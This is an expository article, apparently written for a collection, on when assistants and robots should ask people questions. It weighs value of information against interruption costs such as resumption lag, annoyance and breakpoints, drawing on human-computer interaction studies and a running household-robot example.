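# Interruption costs and human tolerance for questions from assistants and robots

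## What a question from an assistant costs and what it buys

People who hand work to an assistant or a robot usually leave something out. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "book a flight to London", which omits the budget, preferred departure time and acceptable number of layovers. The assistant can guess these details or query the person. A query is any request that an assistant or robot makes to a person for information, a choice, an approval or physical help. Every query takes some of the person's time and attention. Research on when a query is worth making draws on experiments that measure how interruptions affect people at work, and on decision theory about when to acquire information before making a choice.

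Delegating a task does not eliminate interruptions. McFarlane (1998), in *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, pointed out that delegation requires supervision, and that an agent must interrupt its user's other activity to start an interaction. Current agents do this routinely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed millions of interactions between people and agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and asked about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones.

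### The robot and the mugs

A household robot is emptying the dishwasher while its owner writes a letter at the kitchen table. It has seen mugs in two cupboards before, and it estimates a 70% chance that she wants the clean ones in cupboard A and a 30% chance that she wants them in cupboard B. The robot can act and put the mugs in A, it can ask her, or it can wait, stack the plates first, and see whether she takes a mug from one of the cupboards.

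The robot is missing a fact about what the owner values. Computer scientists write such values as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the situation as a two-player game. The human knows the reward function, the robot starts with only a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and both receive the human's payoff. The robot's objective doesn't include learning or asking, but good play involves both because they raise the shared payoff. For example, a robot learning to make coffee might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the two players can do as well as possible even if the robot acts only on the current state of the world and its current belief about the reward function, which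 for the mugs are the state of the kitchen and the 70/30 estimate.

Researchers call these games assistance games. In them, asking a question is an action like opening a cupboard door, which the robot can take at any point in the task, so it need not interview the owner before it starts. *A sketch of helpfulness theory with equivocal principals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions a proof that an agent in such a game has an incentive to ask its questions only as they become relevant. For example, a robot unloading a dishwasher can wait to ask about the cutlery drawer until it takes out a fork.

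A relevant question need not be urgent, though. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that can search for a missing fact, ask a person for it, or work on parts of the task that do not need it. They show that an agent with other work left can do better by asking sooner, since the person can answer while the agent works. For example, a robot with twenty plates left to stack could ask about the mugs now and have the answer by the time it reaches them.

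Training gives many chat assistants little reason to treat questions this way. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate responses and the model learns to produce highly rated ones. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training assistants through assistance games, argues that rating single responses discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging. More computation when a model responds may not help either. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications at higher reasoning effort. That finding is slightly at odds with the Claude figures, but how often a model asks doesn't show whether it picks the right moments.

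### What the answer is worth

A question's value of information is how much better the assistant expects to do by hearing the answer before it acts than by acting at once. A question has no such value if no answer could change what the assistant does next. Dong and colleagues take the concept from the decision theory of Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966).

Without an answer the robot would choose cupboard A. In seven cases out of ten the owner's reply confirms that choice, so the question interrupts her without changing what the robot does. The whole benefit of asking comes from the other three cases, where her reply sends the mugs to B. The size of that benefit depends on how much trouble a mug in the wrong cupboard causes her, which is probably a few seconds of looking. A misplaced medicine bottle would cause a good deal more. Dong and colleagues built this difference into a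 guessing game with two versions. A correct guess at an animal earned the assistant 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, so the same doubt justified more questions in the medical version.

Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise a common measure, expected information gain, which scores a question by how much uncertainty it removes. The robot may be completely unsure whether the owner likes the handles to point left or right, and asking would remove all of that uncertainty, but the answer is worth almost nothing if she hardly cares.

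A question's value also depends on what the robot could learn by acting instead. If the robot puts the first mug in A and the owner calls out "the other one", it has learned her preference after misplacing one mug, and in the seven cases where A was right she has not had to say anything. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested an assistant that compares asking with acting. In question-answering tasks where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often found no gain in asking first. On a benchmark of household tasks with hidden preferences, where it could not rely on such corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned for the task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than a version that always asked. A language model played the user throughout, so the results reflect how well the assistant chose its questions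 and don't account for a real owner's patience.

### What the question costs, and who pays

The costs come in several parts, most of which last longer than the exchange of words.

| Part of the cost | In the kitchen | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The owner hears the robot and looks up from her letter | Person |
| Understanding | She works out which mugs and which cupboards it means | Person |
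| Answering | She remembers, or decides, where mugs go, and tells it | Person |
| Getting back to work | She looks for the sentence she was in the middle of | Person |
| Annoyance | She minds the interruption, more so if the answer was obvious | Person |
| Lost trust | She begins to doubt that the robot can manage a kitchen, and checks its work | Person, and later tasks |
| Worse later answers | She says "A" to the next question without looking up | Later tasks |
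| Delay | The robot stands at the cupboard with the tray | Assistant |

The first four rows follow the timeline in Trafton and Monk's *Task Interruptions*, a review of the experimental literature. A person is busy with a primary task when an alert arrives. After a short gap, she turns to the interruption and deals with it. She then needs time to take up the primary task again, which is called the resumption lag. A robot that records only the exchange misses both the gap before it and the resumption lag after it.

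Wang and colleagues assign separate costs to noticing a question and answering it, because the agent in their model may keep searching after it asks and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. The person has then noticed the question but doesn't have to answer it, as when a kitchen robot says "never mind" after its owner has already looked up. The model also includes a cost for each search and for every period that the task remains unfinished. It has no term for annoyance or trust, and it assumes that every answer is correct.

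Understanding and annoyance depend heavily on which question the assistant asks. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compares two customer-service agents that each ask one question. One asks the customer to confirm the only order she has, and the other proposes a replacement that only she can approve. Counting questions would rate the two agents equally, so the paper gives each question one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have done without it. A language model judges both additions. People who compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions agreed with this measure about which took more effort in 75% of the judgments that were not ties. They had no work of their own to return to, so the measure covers the middle of Trafton and Monk's timeline (dealing with the question) better than its end (resuming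 work).

Some of the evidence that questions make later answers worse comes from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, until the company changed that default for its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of prompts, which shows that the prompts seldom stopped anything. The rate is limited evidence of fatigue, because Anthropic notes that most of the prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands that an attentive user would also approve, and the company published the figure while arguing for a mode that replaces the prompts.

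An assistant loses only time by asking a question, and how much it loses depends on whether it has anything else to do. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, the robot's payoff is the same as its owner's, so her lost time would count against it as much as its own. Real systems have whatever objective their designers gave them. Zhang and colleagues observe that existing evaluations mostly score whether the agent completed the task. An agent tuned to such a score isn't penalized for taking up the owner's time.

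### Four kinds of query

The robot could speak to its owner about the tray of mugs for four reasons, each with different costs and benefits.

A **clarifying question** settles what a request means or what the person prefers in a particular case, such as whether to use cupboard A or cupboard B. Only the owner can answer it with authority. The answer is useful only for that task unless the robot stores it.

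A **teaching question** helps the robot with later tasks. The robot might ask whether the owner likes everyday things near the kettle, or show her two arrangements of a shelf and ask which is better. The answer may help little tonight but a lot over a year, so a designer can justify a longer interruption, preferably at a time when the owner has agreed to give lessons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model teaching as a learning phase followed by a deployment phase in which the robot acts alone. They prove that an expert who just does the task well does not generally give the best lesson. The robot can learn more if she chooses her actions to be informative, and its questions are one way to get her to do that.

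An **approval prompt** asks the owner to allow or refuse one action, such as throwing out a chipped mug. The robot may be quite sure what it would do, but it asks because the action is hard to undo or because the owner wants to make the final decision. The prompt is worth the interruption only when she refuses, or would have refused had she been paying attention.

A **request for help** arises when the robot cannot do something itself, such as open a cupboard door that sticks. In a design roboticists call symbiotic autonomy, a robot does tasks for people and asks them for help with what it cannot do. The robot may also lack a fact about the building. In *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (2021), a home robot looking for a rice cooker asks a person about its goal and its surroundings. A visitor could free the cupboard door as well as the owner can,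 so the robot can choose whom to bother with a request for help, but not with a question about the owner's preferences.

One question can serve as both an approval prompt and a clarifying question. "Shall I put the mugs in A?" asks for approval, but if the owner replies "no, B", the assistant also learns where the mugs should go. Zhang and colleagues count clarifications, confirmations and requests to respond to a suggestion as interruptions. They exempt only exchanges that the rules of the task require, such as checking a customer's identity.

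### Horvitz's principles of 1999

The idea of weighing all this before speaking goes back at least to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, written at Microsoft Research in 1999. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software may take the next step. The paper lists twelve principles. Under several of them, the software should do better than working by hand, be easy to start, stop and correct, behave courteously, remember recent exchanges and keep learning. The others come close to a policy for when to ask questions. The system should reason about its uncertainty over the user's goals, choose actions by their expected value, consider delaying them until they distract less, and make wrong guesses easy to dismiss. When it is unsure, it may open a dialogue, "considering the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly". It should also match the precision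 of its service to its uncertainty, "doing less" but doing it correctly. A robot unsure which of the two cupboards the mugs belong in might leave them on the counter below.

His test case was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead. Asking someone who wants the service is a little worse than just providing it, and asking someone who does not want it is usually better than providing it anyway. So doing nothing is best at low probabilities, acting is best at high ones, and asking is best in a range between them. For the mugs, the scale runs from "surely B" to "surely A", and the robot should ask somewhere in the middle. Whether 70% falls inside that range depends on how bad each outcome is. If asking is bad enough, the range disappears and the robot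 should never ask.

The limits depend on the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the probability the system needs before it acts, and that a rushed user loses more when the system does nothing, which lowers it. From the behaviour of several users, he found that people wanted more time to read longer messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If a question went unanswered, the program displayed an apology and disappeared. Horvitz reported no trial comparing LookOut with a version that never asked, so the paper provides a way of reasoning and a working program but little evidence of how much users gained. LookOut shipped with default values for the costs, which users could change, but Horvitz mostly left open how to find good values for a particular person at a particular moment.

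### The order of the decisions

The designer of the mug robot has to start with how much an interruption disrupts this owner while she writes her letter, because every later choice has to be weighed against that. The designer then has to decide whether the robot should ask immediately, at the end of her paragraph, or when she gets up for tea. Other decisions are how many questions the robot may ask per dishwasher load before she stops thinking about her replies, and what form each should take, since "A or B?" is easier to answer than "where do you keep things?". If other people are in the house, the robot needs a rule for whom to ask. The designer also has to consider how the questions affect her trust in the robot over weeks. The burden of a question can then be measured on the same scale as the harm of a misplaced mug, so that the robot can compare the two. Finally, the designer has to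 choose between testing with a real user and testing with a simulated one, who has no other task to interrupt.

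## Measuring the cost of an interruption

Psychologists measure the effects of an interruption by giving people a task, interrupting it with another, and comparing the results with uninterrupted work. They can time how long people take to make their first action after the interruption or to finish the whole task, count mistakes, or ask people how annoyed or anxious they felt. These measures don't always give the same result, so a designer who wants a figure for the mug question has to know which effect each one reflects.

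### From the alert to the next sentence

A robot's owner is halfway through writing a sentence when the robot chimes. The time between the chime and her turning to the robot is the interruption lag, in which she can still finish a word or decide what to write next. She then deals with the robot's question (the secondary task), and the time she takes to start writing again afterward is the resumption lag. Even after that, her next few actions may be slower than usual, which Monk (2004) called residual disruption in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*.

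Most laboratory work of this kind focuses on the resumption lag. In *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004), 96 students played a planning game in which they supplied simulated tanks with fuel and ammunition. Ten times in each 20-minute block, the computer replaced the game with a radar-screen task that lasted 30 to 45 seconds. When the game returned, the students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first click, compared with 1.9 seconds between clicks at other times. The interruption therefore delayed the first click by about 1.9 seconds.

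A single quick question can delay someone for longer than that. Hodgetts and Jones (2003), in *Interruptions in the Tower of London Task*, had 19 students solve puzzles by moving coloured discs between pegs. After the third move of some puzzles, the screen showed one statement about the order of two letters for the student to mark true or false. The next move took 6.05 seconds, compared with 2.31 seconds in matching puzzles without the question, a difference of about 3.7 seconds. The students had been told to plan the whole solution before they touched a disc, so they had a lot in mind when the question appeared. The delay would probably be shorter in a simpler task, such as copying out an address.

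Residual slowing, the slower pace that persists after a person's first action back on a task, is much smaller than the delay before that action. In one of Monk's experiments, 12 students programmed a simulated video recorder while the computer occasionally blanked the screen for a quarter of a second, one second or five seconds. The first click afterwards took 0.97 seconds after the two shorter blanks and 1.12 seconds after the longest, compared with 0.71 seconds without an interruption. The next three clicks averaged 0.66 to 0.69 seconds each instead of 0.62, a total slowing of between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. Monk's best-supported explanation is that people get faster as they press the same buttons repeatedly, and an interruption undoes part of that gain. Writing a letter involves far less repetition, so the figure may not apply to it.

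### Why resuming takes time

Altmann and Trafton explain the resumption lag with a theory of memory. In their account, a goal is an intention to do something, such as "tell her about the train". Every goal has a level of activation that rises with use and decays with time, and a person acts on whichever goal is most active at that moment. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, give a simple formula for the part that depends on use:

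activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has thought of the goal, and T is the number of seconds since she formed it. Suppose the owner has thought of the train four times in the four seconds before the robot chimes. The goal's activation is ln(4/2), or about 0.7. After 32 seconds in which she thinks only about mugs, it has dropped to ln(4/6), or −0.4. If she thinks of the train four more times before she turns to the robot, its activation at the end of the same period is ln(8/6), or 0.3.

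Rehearsal helps, but if she has brought a goal about the mugs to mind four times in the last four seconds, its activation is still 0.7. According to the theory, she needs cues to raise the older goal's activation so that she can return to the letter. Cues are things she can see or hear that she associates with the goal, such as the half-written sentence in front of her.

Trafton and colleagues tested the value of preparing for an interruption on 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who played the tank game while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight of them got a warning, a small window with a flashing pair of eyes, 8 seconds before each interruption, while the other nine went straight to the radar task. The warned group prepared for 13.5 of their 30 interruptions on average, and the unwarned group for 3.1. Most of the preparation (62%) was thinking about what to do next, and the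 rest was going over what had just happened. In the first session the warned group resumed about 4 seconds sooner. By the second session the difference was no longer reliable, because the unwarned group had learned to resume faster.

This would be weak evidence by itself because each group had so few people, but Hodgetts and Jones got a similar result with a 3-second pause before the true-or-false question. The pause cut the time to the next move from 6.05 to 3.77 seconds.

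Neither warning saved time overall, because the computer froze the primary task while participants waited. They lost 8 seconds to save 4 in one experiment, and 3 seconds to save 2.3 in the other. A robot can avoid this loss by chiming and then letting its owner keep writing until she looks up. Trafton and colleagues calculate from their model that one or two seconds of preparation should be enough, although they did not test a warning that short. They also report that a countdown timer, which they tried first, seemed to distract people from preparing. A plain chime is therefore a better alert than a message she has to read.

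The evidence on visible cues is weaker. Altmann and Trafton gave all 96 students a warning, during which half could still see the game and the other half saw a blank screen. Seeing the game made no difference when the warning lasted 2 or 4 seconds. It had a marginal effect at 6 seconds, and at 8 seconds the students who could see the game resumed reliably faster. That gap seemed to arise because students got slower after looking at a blank screen for longer, which boredom might explain. Altmann and Trafton also concede that people may need the time to take in the screen again, rather than to retrieve a goal. Either explanation gives a designer a reason not to cover the user's work with the question.

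### Errors, annoyance and anxiety

Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured people's feelings as well as their performance. They gave 50 people 18 tasks each, lasting about half a minute apiece. The tasks were of six kinds: adding numbers, counting words, answering questions about a passage, reading a tournament chart, ticking matching words and filling in a form. During the session, 12 windows opened over the work, each asking the participant either to write a title for a news summary or to decide whether to buy or sell shares. The windows opened about halfway through a task for half the participants and between tasks for the other half. The work was otherwise the same for both groups.

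The people whom the window interrupted mid-task took 3% longer to finish a form and 27% longer to finish counting words. The delay ranged from about 1 second for the form to 7.5 seconds for adding numbers. These percentages compare interrupted with uninterrupted tasks within the mid-task group, although the paper's abstract reads as if they compared the two groups. Bailey and Konstan found no reliable difference between the groups in time spent on the primary tasks. They think ordinary variation between people hid the effect.

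The difference in errors was clearer. The mid-task group made about two errors in every ten tasks, compared with one in ten for the other group. But the mid-task group made no more errors on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these people held some attention in reserve for the next window, and so had less for their work. If that is right, a robot that may speak at any moment takes up some of its owner's attention even while it is silent.

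Participants also rated their annoyance from 1 to 25, on a scale that labeled 7 "somewhat annoying" and 13 "annoying". The average was 11.4 for windows that opened mid-task and 7.3 for windows that opened between tasks. Depending on the task, the mid-task ratings were between 31% (reading) and 106% (counting words) higher, although the differences for reading and for the form were borderline statistically significant. Participants filled in a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80, before and after the session. The mid-task group's score rose by 11.7 points and the other group's by 6.3.

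### Why time alone misleads

Some studies have found that interruptions make people faster. Zijlstra and colleagues (1999) found that people interrupted while editing documents finished sooner but felt more anxious. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, likewise found that interrupted people worked faster but with more stress. These interruptions would count as a benefit if only completion time were measured, and an assistant trained on that measure alone would learn to ask more often.

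The likely explanation is that people make up for the lost time by working harder. Bailey and Konstan point out that Zijlstra's participants worked at their own pace, which left them room to speed up, while their own participants were told to work as fast as possible from the start. Altmann and Trafton note that people can catch up over a whole task but not before their first action after an interruption, so the resumption lag shows a cost that the total time does not.

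The stress in Zijlstra's experiment may have come from having more to do, because the interrupted people did the editing and the extra tasks while the others did only the editing. Bailey and Konstan gave both of their groups the same amount of work and still found a larger rise in anxiety in the group interrupted mid-task, so extra work is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Timing the reply can mislead a designer in the same way. Bailey and Konstan's participants dealt with the news and share windows about 15% faster when the windows interrupted a task, though the difference was marginally significant. They were probably hurrying to get back to the task. If so, a robot that judged its questions by how quickly its owner answered would rate them as least disruptive when they annoyed her most.

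### Interruptions at a real desk

In the laboratory, the computer puts the primary task back on the screen when the interruption ends, but people at work have to return to it themselves. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged what 27 of Horvitz's colleagues at Microsoft did on their computers for two weeks, a total of 2,267 hours. Email alerts arrived about four times an hour and instant-message alerts about three times. Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that an alert had caused a switch if, within 15 seconds, the person opened the program that sent it. People did so after 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant-message alerts.

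People in Iqbal and Horvitz's study used the interruption lag much as Altmann and Trafton's theory predicts. Between the alert and the switch, they finished paragraphs at more than ten times their usual rate. After switching, they spent an average of nine and a half minutes away for an email alert, and eight minutes for an instant message, before they returned to any of the programs they had been using. When they had switched at once, they took about another 16 minutes after an email, or 11 after a message, to settle back into the work. Iqbal and Horvitz counted the work as resumed once the person had spent more than 15 seconds on it. This is a much looser measure than the resumption lag, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

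Iqbal and Horvitz also report that people took more than two hours to resume 27% of the suspended tasks. Those delays alone would bring the average to at least 32 minutes, so the reported averages must leave out the longest absences or count a different kind of return.

These minutes overstate the time lost to the alerts. People used the break to read and answer other mail, some of which they would have had to do anyway, and everyone Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed habitually checked email without any alert. The study had no comparison period with the alerts switched off. But it shows how a short interruption can lead to a long one. Once people had left their work, they opened other programs and did not realise how long they had been away. They are therefore likely to underestimate how much time an alert takes from their work.

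The cost of an assistant's question depends a lot on where it appears. If the person has to open a chat window next to her unread messages, she may start on those too. If the question appears beside the document she is editing, she can still see her work and has less reason to leave it. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people returned sooner to windows more than 75% visible than to windows less than 25% visible. Some people may have covered the windows they cared least about, though, so the visibility may not have caused the faster return.

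### A cost sheet for one question

A designer can combine these measurements into an estimate for a single question. The last column applies them to the question "cupboard A or cupboard B?", asked while the owner is mid-sentence.

| Step or effect | Size found | Source | Mug question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning to the question | About 2 s when people switch at once | Iqbal and Horvitz | 2 s |
| Reading and answering | 16–24 s for a short text and a choice | Bailey and Konstan | 5 s (assumed) |
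| Resumption lag, beyond the usual gap between actions | 1.9 s after a radar task | Altmann and Trafton | |
| | 3.7 s after one true-or-false question | Hodgetts and Jones | 3.7 s |
| Residual slowing | 0.1–0.2 s over three actions | Monk | 0.2 s |
| **Total time** | | | **About 11 s** |
| Annoyance, on a scale from 1 to 25 | 11.4 mid-task, 7.3 between tasks | Bailey and Konstan | 11.4 |

The designer should first time a few people answering the actual question and use the result to replace the assumed figure for reading and answering, because that figure varies more than any other in the table. A question that comes with a paragraph of explanation could take 20 seconds to read and answer, and the other rows would then matter much less.

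Bailey and Konstan's slowdown of 1 to 7.5 seconds per task already includes the time people took to resume, so adding it to the total would count that time twice. It is useful as a check, and the 3.9 seconds in the resumption and residual rows fall within its range.

The sheet leaves out errors because they are hard to assign to one question. Bailey and Konstan's mid-task group made 0.11 more errors per task over 15 scored tasks, in a session with 12 interruptions, or about one extra error for every seven interruptions. If an error takes half a minute to correct, each question takes about 4 more seconds. This assumes that errors increase in proportion to the number of questions. If they come from expecting an interruption, as Bailey and Konstan suggest, one question on a quiet evening might cause no errors, and a robot that often asks questions might cause errors even on evenings when it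 asks none. The rise in anxiety is also hard to assign to one question, since participants reported it for a whole session.

If the robot waits until the owner has finished the letter, the estimate falls to about 7 seconds and 7.3 points of annoyance, because Bailey and Konstan found no reliable slowing when the window opened between tasks. Recognising such a breakpoint is a separate problem for the assistant. Combining seconds and annoyance into one measure is another, since it requires an exchange rate between them.

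### Months with the same assistant

The figures in the cost sheet come mostly from people who had first done the interrupting task that day or the day before. The cost in seconds probably falls with practice. Trafton and colleagues' unwarned participants caught up with the warned group within an hour of play, and by the last session an interruption delayed the next action by only a little over a second. An owner who has lived with the robot for six months knows its chime and roughly what it will ask.

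Annoyance may not follow the same course. Bailey and Konstan's participants rated it only once, at the end of a session of about an hour, so we can't tell from their scores whether people get used to interruptions or lose patience with them. The interruptions were also unrelated to anything the participants cared about. The owner has a reason to want the mug question, since her answer determines where she will find her mugs. She might mind it less than a study participant minds being interrupted with a made-up share price, at least the first time, but she might mind it a good deal more if the robot has asked the same thing every evening since March.

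The experiments also required people to respond. Bailey and Konstan told participants to deal with each window as soon as it appeared, and the window covered their work. At home, the owner can say "in a minute" and go on writing. Iqbal and Horvitz's participants did not respond to 59% of email alerts for at least 15 seconds. The cost sheet leaves out questions that she puts off and has to remember, and questions that she forgets while the robot waits with the tray.

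The laboratory tasks were also short and separate. Bailey and Konstan's participants could forget each sum once they had entered the answer, and the two researchers acknowledge that people would carry more over between steps in a larger piece of work. If an owner is interrupted while spending an evening on a letter to a friend, she may lose a turn of phrase for good, and measuring her next pen stroke would not detect that loss.

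An assistant that runs on its user's work computer could collect better figures over time. It could measure her usual gap between keystrokes and subtract it from the delay before she resumes typing after each answer, as Trafton and colleagues did with mouse clicks. It could also occasionally ask her to rate her annoyance, which would show whether it was rising or falling, although each request would be another interruption.

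## Choosing the moment to ask

The best moment for the person is often a poor one for the task. The mug question takes about 11 seconds of the owner's time if the robot interrupts her mid-sentence and about 7 if it waits until she finishes her letter. Waiting is better as long as it doesn't set back the robot's work. But if only mugs are left in the dishwasher, the robot has to stand idle or guess, and if it guesses, it may have filled the wrong cupboard by the time she finishes.

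Researchers have mostly studied the effects of interrupting people separately from the effects of delaying a question. Laboratory experiments on interruption tend to use questions whose answers nobody needs, so a delay does no harm. Recent experiments on AI agents supply a missing fact at a chosen point in the work, without interrupting anyone to get it. A designer therefore has to combine the two sets of results.

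### Four ways to deliver a question

McFarlane distinguishes four ways to time an interruption. In immediate interruption, the robot speaks as soon as it has a question, and the owner has to deal with it. In negotiated interruption, the robot signals that it has a question, and she decides when to hear it. In mediated interruption, a third party decides when, such as a program that estimates how busy she is. In scheduled interruption, questions come at times she knows in advance, such as nine o'clock every evening.

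The theories he reviewed differ on which method should work best. According to one, people delay and soften interruptions to protect each other's dignity. A computer has no dignity to protect, so the most direct method should give the best performance. According to another, adults have a lifetime of practice at negotiating when to start a conversation, so the negotiated method should work best.

McFarlane's *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (2002) tested the methods on 36 people, who played a computer game in which they saved jumpers while a matching task competed for their attention. He measured how many jumpers they saved, how many matches they got wrong or never did, and how long each match had waited by the time they finished it. The method clearly affected performance, but his more specific predictions got mixed support, which he took as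 a sign of trade-offs between the methods. For example, a player who leaves a match until the game is quiet may save more jumpers but finish the match late. McFarlane argues that people can manage several activities at once if the software gives them the right kinds of control.

Scheduling is the simplest method to build. McFarlane describes a study by Hall and Hursch (1982) in which a physicist complained that students from a nearby lab left him no time for important work. After training in time management, he posted a timetable on his door. He accepted only five-second interruptions from 8 to 10 in the morning, problems of up to five minutes from 10 to 12, and no interruptions from 3 to 5. Over eight weeks, his time on important work rose from 28 minutes a day to 2 hours and 19 minutes. The study is weak evidence because it followed one man who wanted to change his habits. But a robot's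 owner could use the same scheme, allowing "A or B?" at any hour and longer questions only in the evening.

Mediation is the hardest to build, because the mediator has to know what the person is doing. McFarlane's example is the Pilot's Associate, a program that tried to infer what the pilot of a single-seat military aircraft intended to do and present suitable information. He reports that attempts at such a system had fallen short because inferring a person's intentions was too difficult, even in one cockpit. Later researchers tried the easier task of predicting when a person has little in mind.

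### Predicting a good moment

A breakpoint is a moment between two steps of a task, when a person has little to hold in mind. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, located breakpoints by asking 25 people to watch recordings of computer tasks and note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the boundaries most viewers agreed on, and that the worst would fall inside steps few agreed on.

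They then gave 16 students three kinds of work: editing a document, summarising a video clip and searching the web for a citation. In most trials a window filled the screen with the opening of a news story, and the student had to choose a title for it. An experimenter watched a copy of the screen and sent the window at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment or a random one. In the search task, the predicted best moment was after the student had copied the citation but before saving it, and the predicted worst was while the student was still looking for it.

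Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best, frustration 49% higher and time pressure 55% higher. Students also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. (The paper's introduction describes the annoyance result as a 56% reduction, but a rise of 56% is a fall of about 36% in the other direction.)

The evidence that a predicted best moment beats a random one is weaker. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments, but only the difference in time pressure was statistically reliable, and 16 people may be too few to detect the other differences. The worst moments also had a disadvantage specific to the video task, because the window covered the clip while the narration kept playing. Many students turned the sound down until they had answered. Adamczyk and Bailey found no effect on resumption lag, but their log recorded events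 only to the nearest second, which would hide most differences of the size found in laboratory studies.

Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, asked which breakpoints are better than others. In earlier work they had ranked breakpoints with a physiological measure of mental workload, which needed special equipment. This time they tried to predict the resumption lag from the structure of the task alone. Twelve people edited videos, planned routes and corrected documents, and windows about share trading interrupted them at breakpoints. Of seven features that Iqbal and Bailey tested, three predicted the lag best:

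ln(lag) = 6.197 + 0.38 × level + 0.158 × carry-over + 0.077 × difficulty

The lag is in milliseconds. Level is 1 for a break between the main parts of a task and higher for smaller breaks within those parts. Carry-over is a rating from 0 to 3 of how much the person has to remember across the break. Difficulty is a rating of the next step, from 1 for moving a mouse to 6 for mental arithmetic.

If the owner has finished her letter and is about to pick up an envelope, with a level of 1, no carry-over and a difficulty of 1, the predicted lag is about 0.8 seconds. If she is between two sentences of a paragraph and already has the next phrase in mind, the level might be 3, the carry-over 2 and the difficulty 5, and the predicted lag is about 3.1 seconds. These figures only illustrate the formula, since it comes from computer tasks and explains 26% of the variation in the lags. One of the four features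 that dropped out was whether the screen offered a visible cue for resuming, which fits the weak evidence for cues in Altmann and Trafton's experiment.

Iqbal and Bailey trained a small neural network to sort breakpoints into low, medium and high disruption, then tested it on 12 other people who made collages and designed forms. The network chose the right class 53% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The typical lags for its three classes were about 0.5, 1.0 and 1.7 seconds, so a good breakpoint saved about 1.2 seconds over a poor one. That is small compared with an 11-second question, so a designer with limited time should make sure that the assistant waits for some breakpoint before working on how to rank them.

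The method also requires someone to describe the steps of the task beforehand. Iqbal and Bailey recommend it for routine, frequent or safety-critical work that people do in much the same order each time. Writing a personal letter is not that kind of work, but a robot can still use coarse signs of a breakpoint, such as its owner putting down the pen or standing up.

Adamczyk and Bailey suggest delivering an urgent message at the best moment before its deadline, with the least conspicuous signal that will get the person's attention. Gluck, Bunt and McGrenere (2007), in *Matching Attentional Draw with Utility in Interruption*, tested a related rule: more useful messages get more noticeable signals. People found these interruptions less annoying and more beneficial than when every message used the same signal, although their workload and performance did not reliably change. Under this rule, the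 mug robot would use a small light for the cupboard question and a chime for a leaking dishwasher.

### Breakpoints in the office

An assistant on a work computer can easily detect one sign of a breakpoint, which is the user switching applications. Tanaka, Taatgen and colleagues (2014), in *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment*, tested this sign on 16 office workers for 14 days each. Their program opened a small window when a worker switched applications or had spent more than five minutes in one. Workers then rated how interruptible they were at that moment, from 1 (absolutely not) to 5 (absolutely), as if a colleague wanted a five-minute conversation.

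Lags were shorter at switches, as the laboratory work predicts. The first keystroke or click came after an average of 3.8 seconds when the window had appeared at a switch and 4.6 seconds when it had appeared during continuous use. Switches without an interruption took 3.6 seconds, so the window added only about 0.2 seconds at a switch. It reliably delayed users who were opening something new, but Tanaka and colleagues detected no delay when users were closing something. An assistant that can tell opening from closing should prefer to ask when the user is closing something.

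A switch was still a poor guide to whether the person wanted to talk. The average rating was 3.1 at switches and 2.9 at other times. Workers rated 104 of the 459 switches as 1 and 111 as 5, so an assistant that always spoke at a switch would have interrupted at a completely unwelcome moment almost as often as at a completely welcome one.

Surprisingly, people took longer to resume after interruptions at moments they had rated more interruptible. The average lag was 3.8 seconds at a rating of 1, but 4.5 at 4 and 4.3 at 5. The pattern was stronger in a smaller set of data from 11 students. Tanaka and colleagues speculate that people absorbed in their work hurry back to it, while people between tasks see no reason to rush. If so, resumption lags can mislead an assistant just as reply times can, by making the least welcome interruptions seem less disruptive. The laboratory studies avoided this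 problem by telling participants to resume as quickly as possible.

### Questions about the work in hand

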